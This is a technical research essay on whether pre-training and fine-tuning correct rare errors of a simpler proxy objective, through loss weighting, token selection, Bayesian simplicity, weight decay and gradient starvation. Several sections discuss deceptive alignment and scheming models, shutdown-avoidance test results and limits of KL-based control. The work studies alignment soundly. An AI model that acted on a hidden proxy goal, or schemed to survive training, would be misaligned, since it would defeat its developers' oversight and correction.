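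On puzzles that ask which word a pattern of characters depicts, the log loss did far better than −p. In the 2025 version of the paper, Li and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.20% of them after training with the log loss and none after training with −p. The researchers attribute the difference to how well the models predicted the correct tokens before fine-tuning. The average probability they gave those tokens was about 0.8 in mathematics, 0.5 in medicine and 0.01 in the puzzles. When a model already predicts well, a surprising token in the training data is often noise or an arbitrary choice of words, and training the model to reproduce it can do harm.

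Judged by average probability, a model that follows a proxy looks strong, since it predicts almost every token well. A developer who used this measure to choose the loss would pick one that suppresses the correction where the proxy is confidently wrong. These fine-tuning experiments suggest that a proxy could survive fine-tuning with such a loss, even if the data contain exceptions to the proxy. They don't show that pre-training protects proxies in this way, since pre-training normally uses the log loss.

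Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, describe the underlying dilemma. A low probability can mean that the model has something to learn or that the training data are wrong, and the probability alone doesn't reveal which. They propose two losses that adjust α from token to token. In one, α depends on the probability of the correct token:

α = (1 − √(1 − p)) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

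At p = 0.001 this is only 0.00025, so the correction of "cancle" would keep more than 99% of its strength. The other, DEFT, raises α when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. The proxy gives "cancel" a probability of 0.989, so DEFT should behave much like −p here and suppress the correction. DEFT did well in the paper's fine-tuning tests, again because a confident model is often right.

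One could also amplify surprising tokens. With α = −1, the signal at p = 0.001 is 999, about 1,000 times that of the log loss, and nobody has to know where the proxy fails. But every unforeseeable typo and random password would receive the same boost. The predictions that minimize this loss would also be proportional to the square roots of the true probabilities, so two tokens with true probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 would be predicted at roughly 0.81 and 0.19.

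### Letting another model choose the tokens

Comparing a model's loss with a second model's can separate useful surprises from noise. *Rho-1* (2024) trains a language model only on the tokens where its loss most exceeds that of a reference model. The reference model, trained on high-quality text, stands in for the best possible predictor. If both models have high loss on a password, the difference is small and training skips it.

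Whether this would catch the proxy depends on the reference model. If the reference model copies "cancle" with probability 0.95, the difference in loss is about 6.9 nats and the token is almost certain to be selected. If it follows the same proxy, the difference is zero and the token is left out of training. The second case is quite likely, because high-quality text contains few garbled quotations that could teach the reference model to copy them. According to *ssToken* (2025), the method favours tokens whose loss falls during training and passes over those whose loss stays high as too difficult or noisy. A proxy's rare errors would look just like these noisy tokens, so the method could pass over them too.

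*LightReasoner* (2025) instead selects the points where a strong model's predictions diverge most from those of a weaker model in the same family. This could reveal a proxy that only the weaker model still follows, but not one that both models follow.

Training on selected tokens has mixed results even on ordinary tasks. *CHERRY* reports that *Rho-1* and a related method cut the number of pre-training tokens by a factor of five to ten, but its own version, which selects tokens by their meaning, needed an extra loss term to prevent collapse. In *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 16.66% on a mathematics test after fine-tuning on every token, 14.67% with the selection from *Rho-1* and 11.27% with a random selection. The model trained on every token lost more of its general ability, so *Rho-1* did slightly better overall. None of these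 comparisons measured errors on one token in a billion, and a gain in average performance is weak evidence about such errors.

### Adding examples instead of weight

Upsampling means showing a model more of some kind of text. Repeating an example 1,000 times adds as much to the expected gradient as giving it a weight of 1,000, but the training program can spread the copies over many batches. This avoids sudden large updates and lets the model adjust between copies. Under Adam, the copies also move isolated parameters further, whereas the optimiser mostly cancels out a weight on a single encounter. The disadvantage is that repetition encourages memorisation, as the experiments on learning facts showed.

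New examples avoid this disadvantage, and they would be easy to produce for the proxy that predicts a competent writer. A program could insert typing errors into ordinary emails and add replies that quote them exactly. Ten million such emails, each with 100 tokens and one copied mistake, would make up only 0.01% of a run of ten trillion tokens. They would raise the share of tokens that are copied mistakes from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁶, or four in every batch. Some of the replies should correct the errors, though, because the model would learn too high a probability for copied mistakes if every added copy were exact.

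Adding a small amount of text to the training data can change a model's behaviour well beyond the examples in that text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and tested them on scenarios in which an AI system can, for example, accept or avoid being shut down. When about 1% of the training tokens came from synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, the model chose the harmful option 9% of the time instead of 45%. On questions that had no matching synthetic documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. However, 1% is 10,000 times a share of 10⁻⁶, and the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to change.

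### Searching for unknown divergences

Loss weights, group DRO and added examples all work best when someone already knows where the proxy fails. Hubinger and colleagues consider adversarial training as a remedy for unknown failures. Their version searches a very wide range of situations for those that expose the model's current objective. This guarantees the right result only if every rival objective that training could reach more easily than the base objective disagrees with the base objective in some training situation, and training rewards the base objective there.

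Hubinger and colleagues argue that this becomes exponentially harder as the base objective becomes more complex. Suppose an objective's length in bits measures how hard it is to reach. There are about 2ⁿ objectives shorter than n bits, so a base objective of 50 bits has about 10¹⁵ easier alternatives, and each extra bit doubles that number. They conclude that ruling out all of these alternatives would be very difficult, though not impossible, for a complicated base objective.

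One example can count against many rivals at once, so the number of examples needed to rule them out doesn't have to grow exponentially, even though the number of rivals does. A single exact copy of "cancle" is evidence against every rule that would have corrected it. If each well-chosen example eliminated half of the remaining rivals, 50 examples would be enough to rule out 10¹⁵ of them.

Even examples drawn at random rule out rivals quickly. A rival that disagrees with the base objective on a share ε of inputs escapes N independent examples with a probability of about e^(−εN). With 2ⁿ rivals, the probability that at least one of them escapes is at most 2ⁿe^(−εN). To keep this below δ, the training text needs

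N ≥ (n log 2 + log(1/δ)) / ε.

For 1,000 bits, a share of 10⁻⁹ and δ = 1%, this comes to about 700 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the ten-trillion-token run. Doubling the bits roughly doubles the tokens needed. The real requirement is higher, because similar examples cluster and one unpredictable token is only weak evidence. Rivals that diverge on a much smaller share of inputs can still go uncorrected. But for a share of 10⁻⁹, a large model's training text probably already contains the evidence, so the harder task is getting training to use it.

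The length of an objective's description in bits is also a questionable measure of how easily training can reach it. Gradient descent doesn't try objectives in order of length, and most short descriptions would specify rules that predict ordinary text badly. Training eliminates those rules without any adversarial search. The dangerous alternatives to next-token prediction are the ones that predict nearly all text well, and we don't know how many there are.

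An adversarial search also needs a way to identify failures. In the maze experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where searching for difficult levels often helped, success was easy to measure because the agent either reached the cheese or didn't. In text, a high loss may only mean that nobody could have predicted the next token. If one ordinary token in a hundred has a loss as high as the copied "cancle", there are ten million such tokens for every encounter with a divergence of share 10⁻⁹. A search that selected only for high loss would therefore find mostly ordinary tokens.

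The search could invent its own inputs, but then there would be no real text to check the model's predictions against. A program can supply the right answer for exact quotations, because the rule is known. Someone would have to judge how a real document would continue if nobody had noticed the proxy, and a person who also tends to correct spelling might make the same mistake as the model.

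## When does a simpler proxy outweigh its rare errors?

A proxy can survive if it is simpler than full next-token prediction and this advantage outweighs the loss from its rare errors. For an ideal Bayesian learner, the advantage is a fixed number of bits, and a few dozen errors may be enough to cancel it. Under constant weight decay, training for longer doesn't help correct the proxy, and its errors have to make up a large enough share of the text. Neither calculation describes real training exactly, and what a model learns from ordinary text can also correct a proxy or preserve it.

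### A simpler rule or an added exception

Suppose a model has never learned that exact quotations keep their mistakes, so it predicts standard spelling everywhere. Its description is shorter than the best predictor's because it lacks this rule, so a preference for simplicity favors it. Now suppose a model has learned the rule but still corrects the mistakes in messages dated 29 February. Its description is longer than the best predictor's because it must also include the date and what to do about it. A preference for simplicity disfavors this exception, even if the training data contains no garbled message with that date.

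Predicting what a competent writer would write could be simpler or more complex than predicting the actual next token. If a model predicts each word from grammar and spelling alone, learning to copy earlier text would make it more complex. But a good model has to copy surnames and order numbers, because it can't guess them. Once it can copy, the shortest rule is to copy everything, and correcting mistakes takes an additional step. The same errors could therefore come from a rule that is simpler than next-token prediction early in training and from one that is more complex later.

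A proxy also tends to be shorter when the model's inputs make it easier to define than the base objective. In the evolution example used by Hubinger and colleagues, a brain can define pain by a signal it already receives, whereas a definition of reproductive success must describe genes and descendants. For a language model, the base objective is easy to define because the next token is part of the training text. A proxy can therefore be shorter only by leaving out knowledge that prediction requires, such as how writers handle typos in quotations.

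Researchers disagree about whether a deceptive model would be simpler than an honest one. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about a paper on imitation learning, one participant expects the deceptive model to be longer, because it must both compute the right predictions and decide when to depart from them. Another replies that a short program can generate and run a longer one, so a model that works out how a person behaves could be shorter than a direct simulation of that person, even though it contains the simulation. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) argues that there is no known way to prove that a model with its own goals must be more complex than one that simply predicts. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject the argument that deceptive alignment makes advanced imitators of humans an extinction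 risk.

### How many encounters cancel a head start

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each model it considers. After each token, it multiplies a model's probability by the probability that the model gave to that token, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model that takes L bits to describe starts with a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. A proxy that is k bits shorter than the best predictor then starts with odds of 2ᵏ to 1 in its favour. If each encounter costs the proxy b bits, meaning that it gives the observed token 2⁻ᵇ times the best predictor's probability, the odds after n encounters are

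2^(k − bn).

The proxy loses its lead after k/b encounters.

With k = 100 and b = 5, the odds start at about 10³⁰ to 1 in the proxy's favor and are even after 20 encounters. If one token in a billion is an encounter, that takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ tokens, or 0.2% of a ten-trillion-token run. After another ten encounters, the odds are about 10¹⁵ to 1 against the proxy. In the quoted email, the average penalty is 6.4 nats, or 9.2 bits, so the odds are even after about 11 encounters.

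The figure of 100 bits comes from the discussion of imitation learning, where one participant would not be surprised if a trillion-bit model needed 100 more bits to have the intended aim than to be deceptive. That is a small advantage for a proxy that makes regular errors. After the 10,000 encounters in the ten-trillion-token run, a proxy would still be ahead only if it were more than 50,000 bits shorter than the best predictor. At a share of 10⁻¹³, the run contains about one encounter, and an advantage of six bits would be enough.

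A Bayesian learner gives full weight to each input where the proxy errs, regardless of what else is in the batch. If a real model still followed the proxy after thousands of such inputs, the proxy's simplicity would therefore be an unlikely explanation, unless its description was far shorter than that of next-token prediction. It would be more plausible that the optimiser had difficulty using the evidence.

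### A limit on the total error

A Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted average of all its models. If the best predictor is among them and starts with probability w, this average gives any text at least w times the probability that the best predictor gives it. So, however long the text is,

total excess loss ≤ log(1/w).

If the best predictor takes a million bits to describe, the learner's total excess loss is at most about a million bits. If each error adds five bits, the learner makes at most about 200,000 errors on average.

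Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, contrast a weighted average of models with a learner that uses only the model it currently considers most probable. If the best predictor starts with probability w, the second learner's total error can grow in proportion to 1/w instead of log(1/w). In the worst case, a large number of models, say a million, each differ from the best predictor at a different single step, and all start slightly more probable than it. A learner that uses one model at a time can then make a million errors, because each error eliminates only one model. With a weighted average, the one wrong model at each step has little influence, and the total excess loss is about 20 bits.

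A participant in the online discussion compares training, which produces one set of parameters, to a search for the single most probable model. The worst case matters less if many models make the same error. Cohen and colleagues point out that if half of the models confidently predict one thing and half another, a single observation nearly doubles the probability of the correct model. In the same way, an exact copy of "cancle" lowers the probability of every model that would correct the spelling.

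The bound limits how much error there can be, but not where the errors occur. They could all fall in garbled quotations, or in the situations where they do the most harm. This is a particular concern if another process searches for the errors. Developers often train a model with rewards while limiting its KL divergence from an earlier model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues show theoretically, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, that this limit doesn't reliably control an advanced agent when the earlier model is a Bayesian predictor of trusted behaviour.

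The 2021 paper on imitation learning proposes a learner that avoids acting where its models disagree. It considers several of the most probable models and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person it is imitating what to do. In a toy test with about half a million models, it asked an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps. The guarantee requires the correct model to be among those considered, and the bound on how often the learner asks grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/w, where w is the correct model's prior probability. Comparing models can reveal a proxy only if at least one of the plausible models doesn't follow it.

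### Weight decay and the share of errors

Weight decay also favours simpler solutions, but its effect doesn't fade as evidence accumulates. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, use a common formulation in which training minimises

cross-entropy loss + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose this sum is larger for the best predictor than for the proxy, and call the difference D. The proxy then has the lower total if

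ε × K < λD/2,

where K is its average excess loss on the divergence set.

For example, in a model with a billion weights of about 0.02 each and λ = 10⁻⁶, the whole penalty is 0.2 nats, and each additional weight of that size adds 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. In the email example, at a share of 10⁻⁹, the proxy's excess loss is 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ nats per token, so correcting it lowers the total only if the correction needs fewer than 32 additional weights. A correction that needs 10,000 lowers the total only if the share is above about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

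The condition for constant weight decay doesn't depend on the length of the run, because both sides are averages per token. A Bayesian learner applies its preference for simplicity once, while the evidence from the text keeps adding up. This is why *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) calculates the probability of a set of parameters from the summed loss instead of the average. A simplicity advantage of 100 bits, spread over ten trillion tokens, is 7 × 10⁻¹² nats per token, about a thousandth of the proxy's excess loss. The Bayesian condition therefore depends on how many rare inputs the learner encounters, while the weight decay condition depends on their share of the training data.

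Many language models train with AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step, without rescaling the shrinkage as it does the gradient. Training no longer minimises the simple total above, and a rare correction in isolated weights can grow much larger than the condition suggests. In the earlier example, with one encounter every 250 steps, Adam could hold such a weight at around 0.23, more than ten times the typical size.

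Weight decay can also remove a learned exception once the relevant inputs stop appearing in training. Suppose a model corrects mistakes in messages dated 29 February, and this behavior depends on weights that nothing else uses. If those weights shrink by 0.003% per step at a constant learning rate, they halve about every 23,000 steps and practically vanish over 2.5 million steps. If the model also uses the weights for ordinary text, gradients from that text keep them in place, and the exception may remain too.

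### Competing solutions in grokking

Varma and colleagues use the same trade-off between loss and weight size to explain grokking, the late switch from memorised answers to a general algorithm. They propose that two circuits, or internal mechanisms, compete to produce the network's logits, one by memorising and the other by generalising. The network learns to memorise first because that is faster, but the general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally large logits with smaller weights. After every training answer is correct, training can still lower the total of loss and weight penalty by strengthening the general circuit and shrinking the memorising one.

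The researchers built a simple simulation to check that these conditions were enough. When they made the general circuit less efficient than the memorising one, it never grew. When both circuits developed equally fast, the network generalised without delay.

A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A general circuit already handles new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues tested this with small transformers that added two numbers from 0 to 112 and gave the remainder after division by 113. Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to produce the same logits when the training set was larger. For networks that used the general algorithm, the size of the training set did not affect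 the weights needed.

Next, the researchers took networks that had learned the general algorithm and continued training them on only part of the data. If that part was smaller than the critical size, accuracy on other problems fell to almost zero, an effect they call ungrokking. The transition was sharp, and the final accuracy didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay. They found the same pattern on many other tasks. They also trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. At least six clearly settled at an intermediate accuracy (83% in one run), as one would expect from two evenly matched circuits.

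A language model could similarly correct a proxy by memorising exceptions, one for "cancle", another for "form" and so on, or by learning the general rule that exact quotations keep all their mistakes. Each memorised exception adds to the sum of squared weights, while the rule adds a fixed amount. If the rule adds as much as 500 exceptions do, it adds less than memorising once the text contains more than 500 different mistakes. Repeating the same few mistakes doesn't favour the rule in this way, which is another reason to expect varied examples to correct the proxy better than copies of one email.

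Ungrokking suggests that a model can also lose a correction. Varma and colleagues describe it as a special case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an ability as it trains on something else. In their experiments, removing examples was enough to cause ungrokking. If quoted messages disappear from the last phase of a language model's training, the rule for copying mistakes stops lowering the loss but still adds to the penalty, so the model could lose the rule. However, the small networks in the experiments trained until they converged, whereas the last phase of pre-training is short and often has a low learning rate.

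Weight decay might also help preserve copying. Varma and colleagues cite research by Singh and others on networks that learn to use patterns in the context, using components called induction heads. This ability remained strong in networks trained with weight decay, but networks trained without it later replaced the ability with associations stored in their weights. Varma and colleagues suspect that using the context is the general solution and, as in grokking, is more efficient than memorizing.

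In these experiments, both circuits fit the training data, so weight decay only has to favour one of them. In the rare-gradient argument, it also has to outweigh the proxy's higher loss. The explanation of grokking is also incomplete, since it depends on weight decay and some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency to matter in language models too, but these models contain many circuits, none of which predicts perfectly. They expect a sharp transition only where there are no intermediate solutions between the memorising and general ones.

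### Gradient starvation

A proxy can also weaken the gradient that would otherwise teach the model a better rule. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where the most frequent features reduce the gradient for the least frequent ones, so the network learns the least frequent features more slowly.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a small network to separate two clusters of points. When no straight line could separate the clusters, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. After they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the clusters, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and Adam made no difference. Once the network could classify the points confidently from one coordinate, they produced too little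 gradient for it to learn the other.

The researchers prove a version of this for simplified networks whose outputs depend linearly on their parameters, with two classes and two overlapping features. In these networks, making the stronger feature even stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. Penalising large logits instead of large weights removes this interaction in their equations, and in the experiment it produced a curved boundary.

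Starvation doesn't weaken the direct correction of the proxy, because it happens on inputs that the network already gets right. The proxy is confidently wrong about "cancle", so the logit gradient there is close to its maximum. But the model may lose indirect help from the rest of the quotation. If it already gives "order" a probability of 0.99 from grammar, training on that word does little to teach it to copy. Copying still improves many predictions, since the model can't tell from grammar alone which day the customer meant. A proxy that copies everything except spelling mistakes would cause more severe starvation, because it predicts all the correctly spelled words as well as an exact copier does.

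A similar argument can be made about goals. Gradient descent follows the steepest path, which needn't be the shortest. Early in training, the model learns rules based on the few concepts it has, and replacing those rules later brings the diminishing returns described earlier. But as the model gets better at pursuing a proxy, the cases where the proxy fails can add more to the loss, which strengthens the gradient against it.

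### Counting the alternatives

If many rules predict the text almost perfectly and only a few predict it exactly, one might expect training to find one of the imperfect rules. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) describes the general argument that when a space contains far more of one kind of thing than another, we should expect the more common kind unless we have a strong reason not to.

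Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* makes a similar argument, that many different goals could give a model a reason to scheme (much as in deceptive alignment), whereas a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal. Carlsmith is most persuaded by a looser version, that training could produce a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training prevents it.

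Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise. They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Any set of answers to the other problems is compatible with the training data, and almost all of those sets are wrong, but the network still generalised. Bad solutions are also easy to reach. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks to be nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. These networks were often close in parameter space to the ones that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data.

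Commenters on the post defend a version of the argument that weights each possibility by its simplicity. A rule with a short description leaves more parameters free to vary, so more parameter settings produce it. Counting settings instead of rules then correctly predicts that networks usually generalise. In the Bayesian calculation, the number of proxies matters much less than their length. A thousand equally short proxies together have a head start only ten bits larger than one proxy has. If they all fail on the same inputs, training needs just two more encounters to overcome those ten bits, at five bits per encounter. If each fails on different inputs, training needs separate evidence against each.

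Carlsmith also discusses whether schemers might be favoured because their goals can be very simple. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" has no clear meaning here, and that the argument is circular if the word means only that training is likely to produce the model. They prefer to rely on the measured biases of neural networks, which tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue, so they expect this bias to work against scheming.

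The same bias could favor the competent-writer proxy, which predicts "cancel" in the quotation whether the customer typed "cancel" or "cancle". The best predictor would change its prediction to match the customer's spelling, even though the two versions differ only by two swapped letters in a long context. How much this matters depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary, because the two spellings may split into quite different tokens.

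### How closely gradient descent matches a Bayesian learner

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one participant agrees that modeling gradient descent as a Bayesian learner is relevant, but expects most of the risk to come from the differences. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, measured some of the similarities and differences on small two-class tasks, such as sorting images or film reviews. For each experiment, they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks and recorded how often each pattern of answers on the test data occurred. They then estimated how often the same pattern would occur among networks with randomly drawn parameters that fit the training data.

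The two sets of probabilities correlated closely, and both were much higher for simple patterns with few errors. The optimiser and batch size had smaller effects. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias towards simplicity comes mainly from how parameters map to functions, and less from gradient descent.

Their experiments included only networks that made no errors on the training data. In the Bayesian calculation, a single training error reduces a network's probability to zero, so one training example that a proxy got wrong would eliminate it. The close match therefore shows which solution training tends to find among those that fit perfectly, but not how long training would keep a proxy that fits almost perfectly.

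*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) explains that gradient descent with a constant learning rate first moves towards an optimum, then noise makes it bounce around nearby. With the right settings, this movement approximates sampling parameters from the Bayesian posterior. But it stays near one optimum, so it wouldn't weigh a proxy against a better predictor elsewhere in parameter space.

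The match also requires the noise to be equally strong in all directions and constant over time, according to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. The strength of the noise corresponds to a temperature, which must equal 1. At a higher temperature T, the evidence from each encounter counts only 1/T as much. If the proxy's 100-bit advantage comes from the number of parameter settings that produce the proxy, the temperature doesn't reduce that advantage. At a temperature of 1,000, the proxy would then keep its lead for 20,000 encounters instead of 20, and the ten-trillion-token run contains only 10,000 encounters at a share of 10⁻⁹.

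### Correction by other text

Training on one context changes the predictions in others through the weights they share. For a small step of gradient descent on a context c′, the change in the logits at context c is approximately

Δz(c) = −η J(c) J(c′)ᵀ (p_θ − e_y),

where J is the table of rates at which the logits change with the parameters, and p_θ − e_y is the logit gradient at c′. Training on a copied surname therefore helps with "cancle" if the two call for similar parameter changes, and makes the error worse if they call for opposite ones.

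These indirect effects can be larger than the direct correction. Suppose one token in 10,000 is part of a quotation and one in a billion is a copied mistake. Ordinary quoted tokens then outnumber copied mistakes by about 100,000 to one. Even if each ordinary quoted token changes the prediction of "cancle" only a thousandth as much as a copied mistake does, the ordinary tokens together have 100 times the effect of the copied mistakes.

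Whether this helps depends on whether the model learns from ordinary quotations to repeat the original exactly or to repeat its content in standard spelling. The effect also fades as the model gets better at predicting ordinary quoted words, because their average gradient approaches zero. So most indirect correction has to happen while the model is still learning to handle quotations. In the experiment with invented facts, by contrast, continued training on common predictions damaged the model's ability to combine facts, which no training example directly protected.

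Random drift can also change the rare predictions. In the toy problem with gradient descent, suppose a parameter starts at 1, its best value is 0 and the learning rate is 1. If the rare input occurs with a frequency of 10⁻⁹ per token, its corrections reduce the parameter only to about 0.9975 over 2.5 million steps. If every token also adds a random gradient of about 1, averaging over batches of 4 million tokens leaves random movements of about 0.0005 per step, which add up to about 0.8 over the run. This drift is roughly 300 times the correction and equally likely to go in the wrong direction. Random changes are more likely to break a rule that depends on many weights than to create one, so drift could disrupt the proxy's rare predictions without teaching the model to copy exactly.

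Training on common text reverses drift only where the drift worsens predictions on that text, so the model can forget behavior that matters only on rare inputs. If garbled quotations occur only early in training, later text can gradually erase what the model learned from them. It can also erase an unusual response to a rare date that never comes up again. But a proxy that helps predict ordinary text is much less likely to fade this way, because nearly every batch reinforces it.
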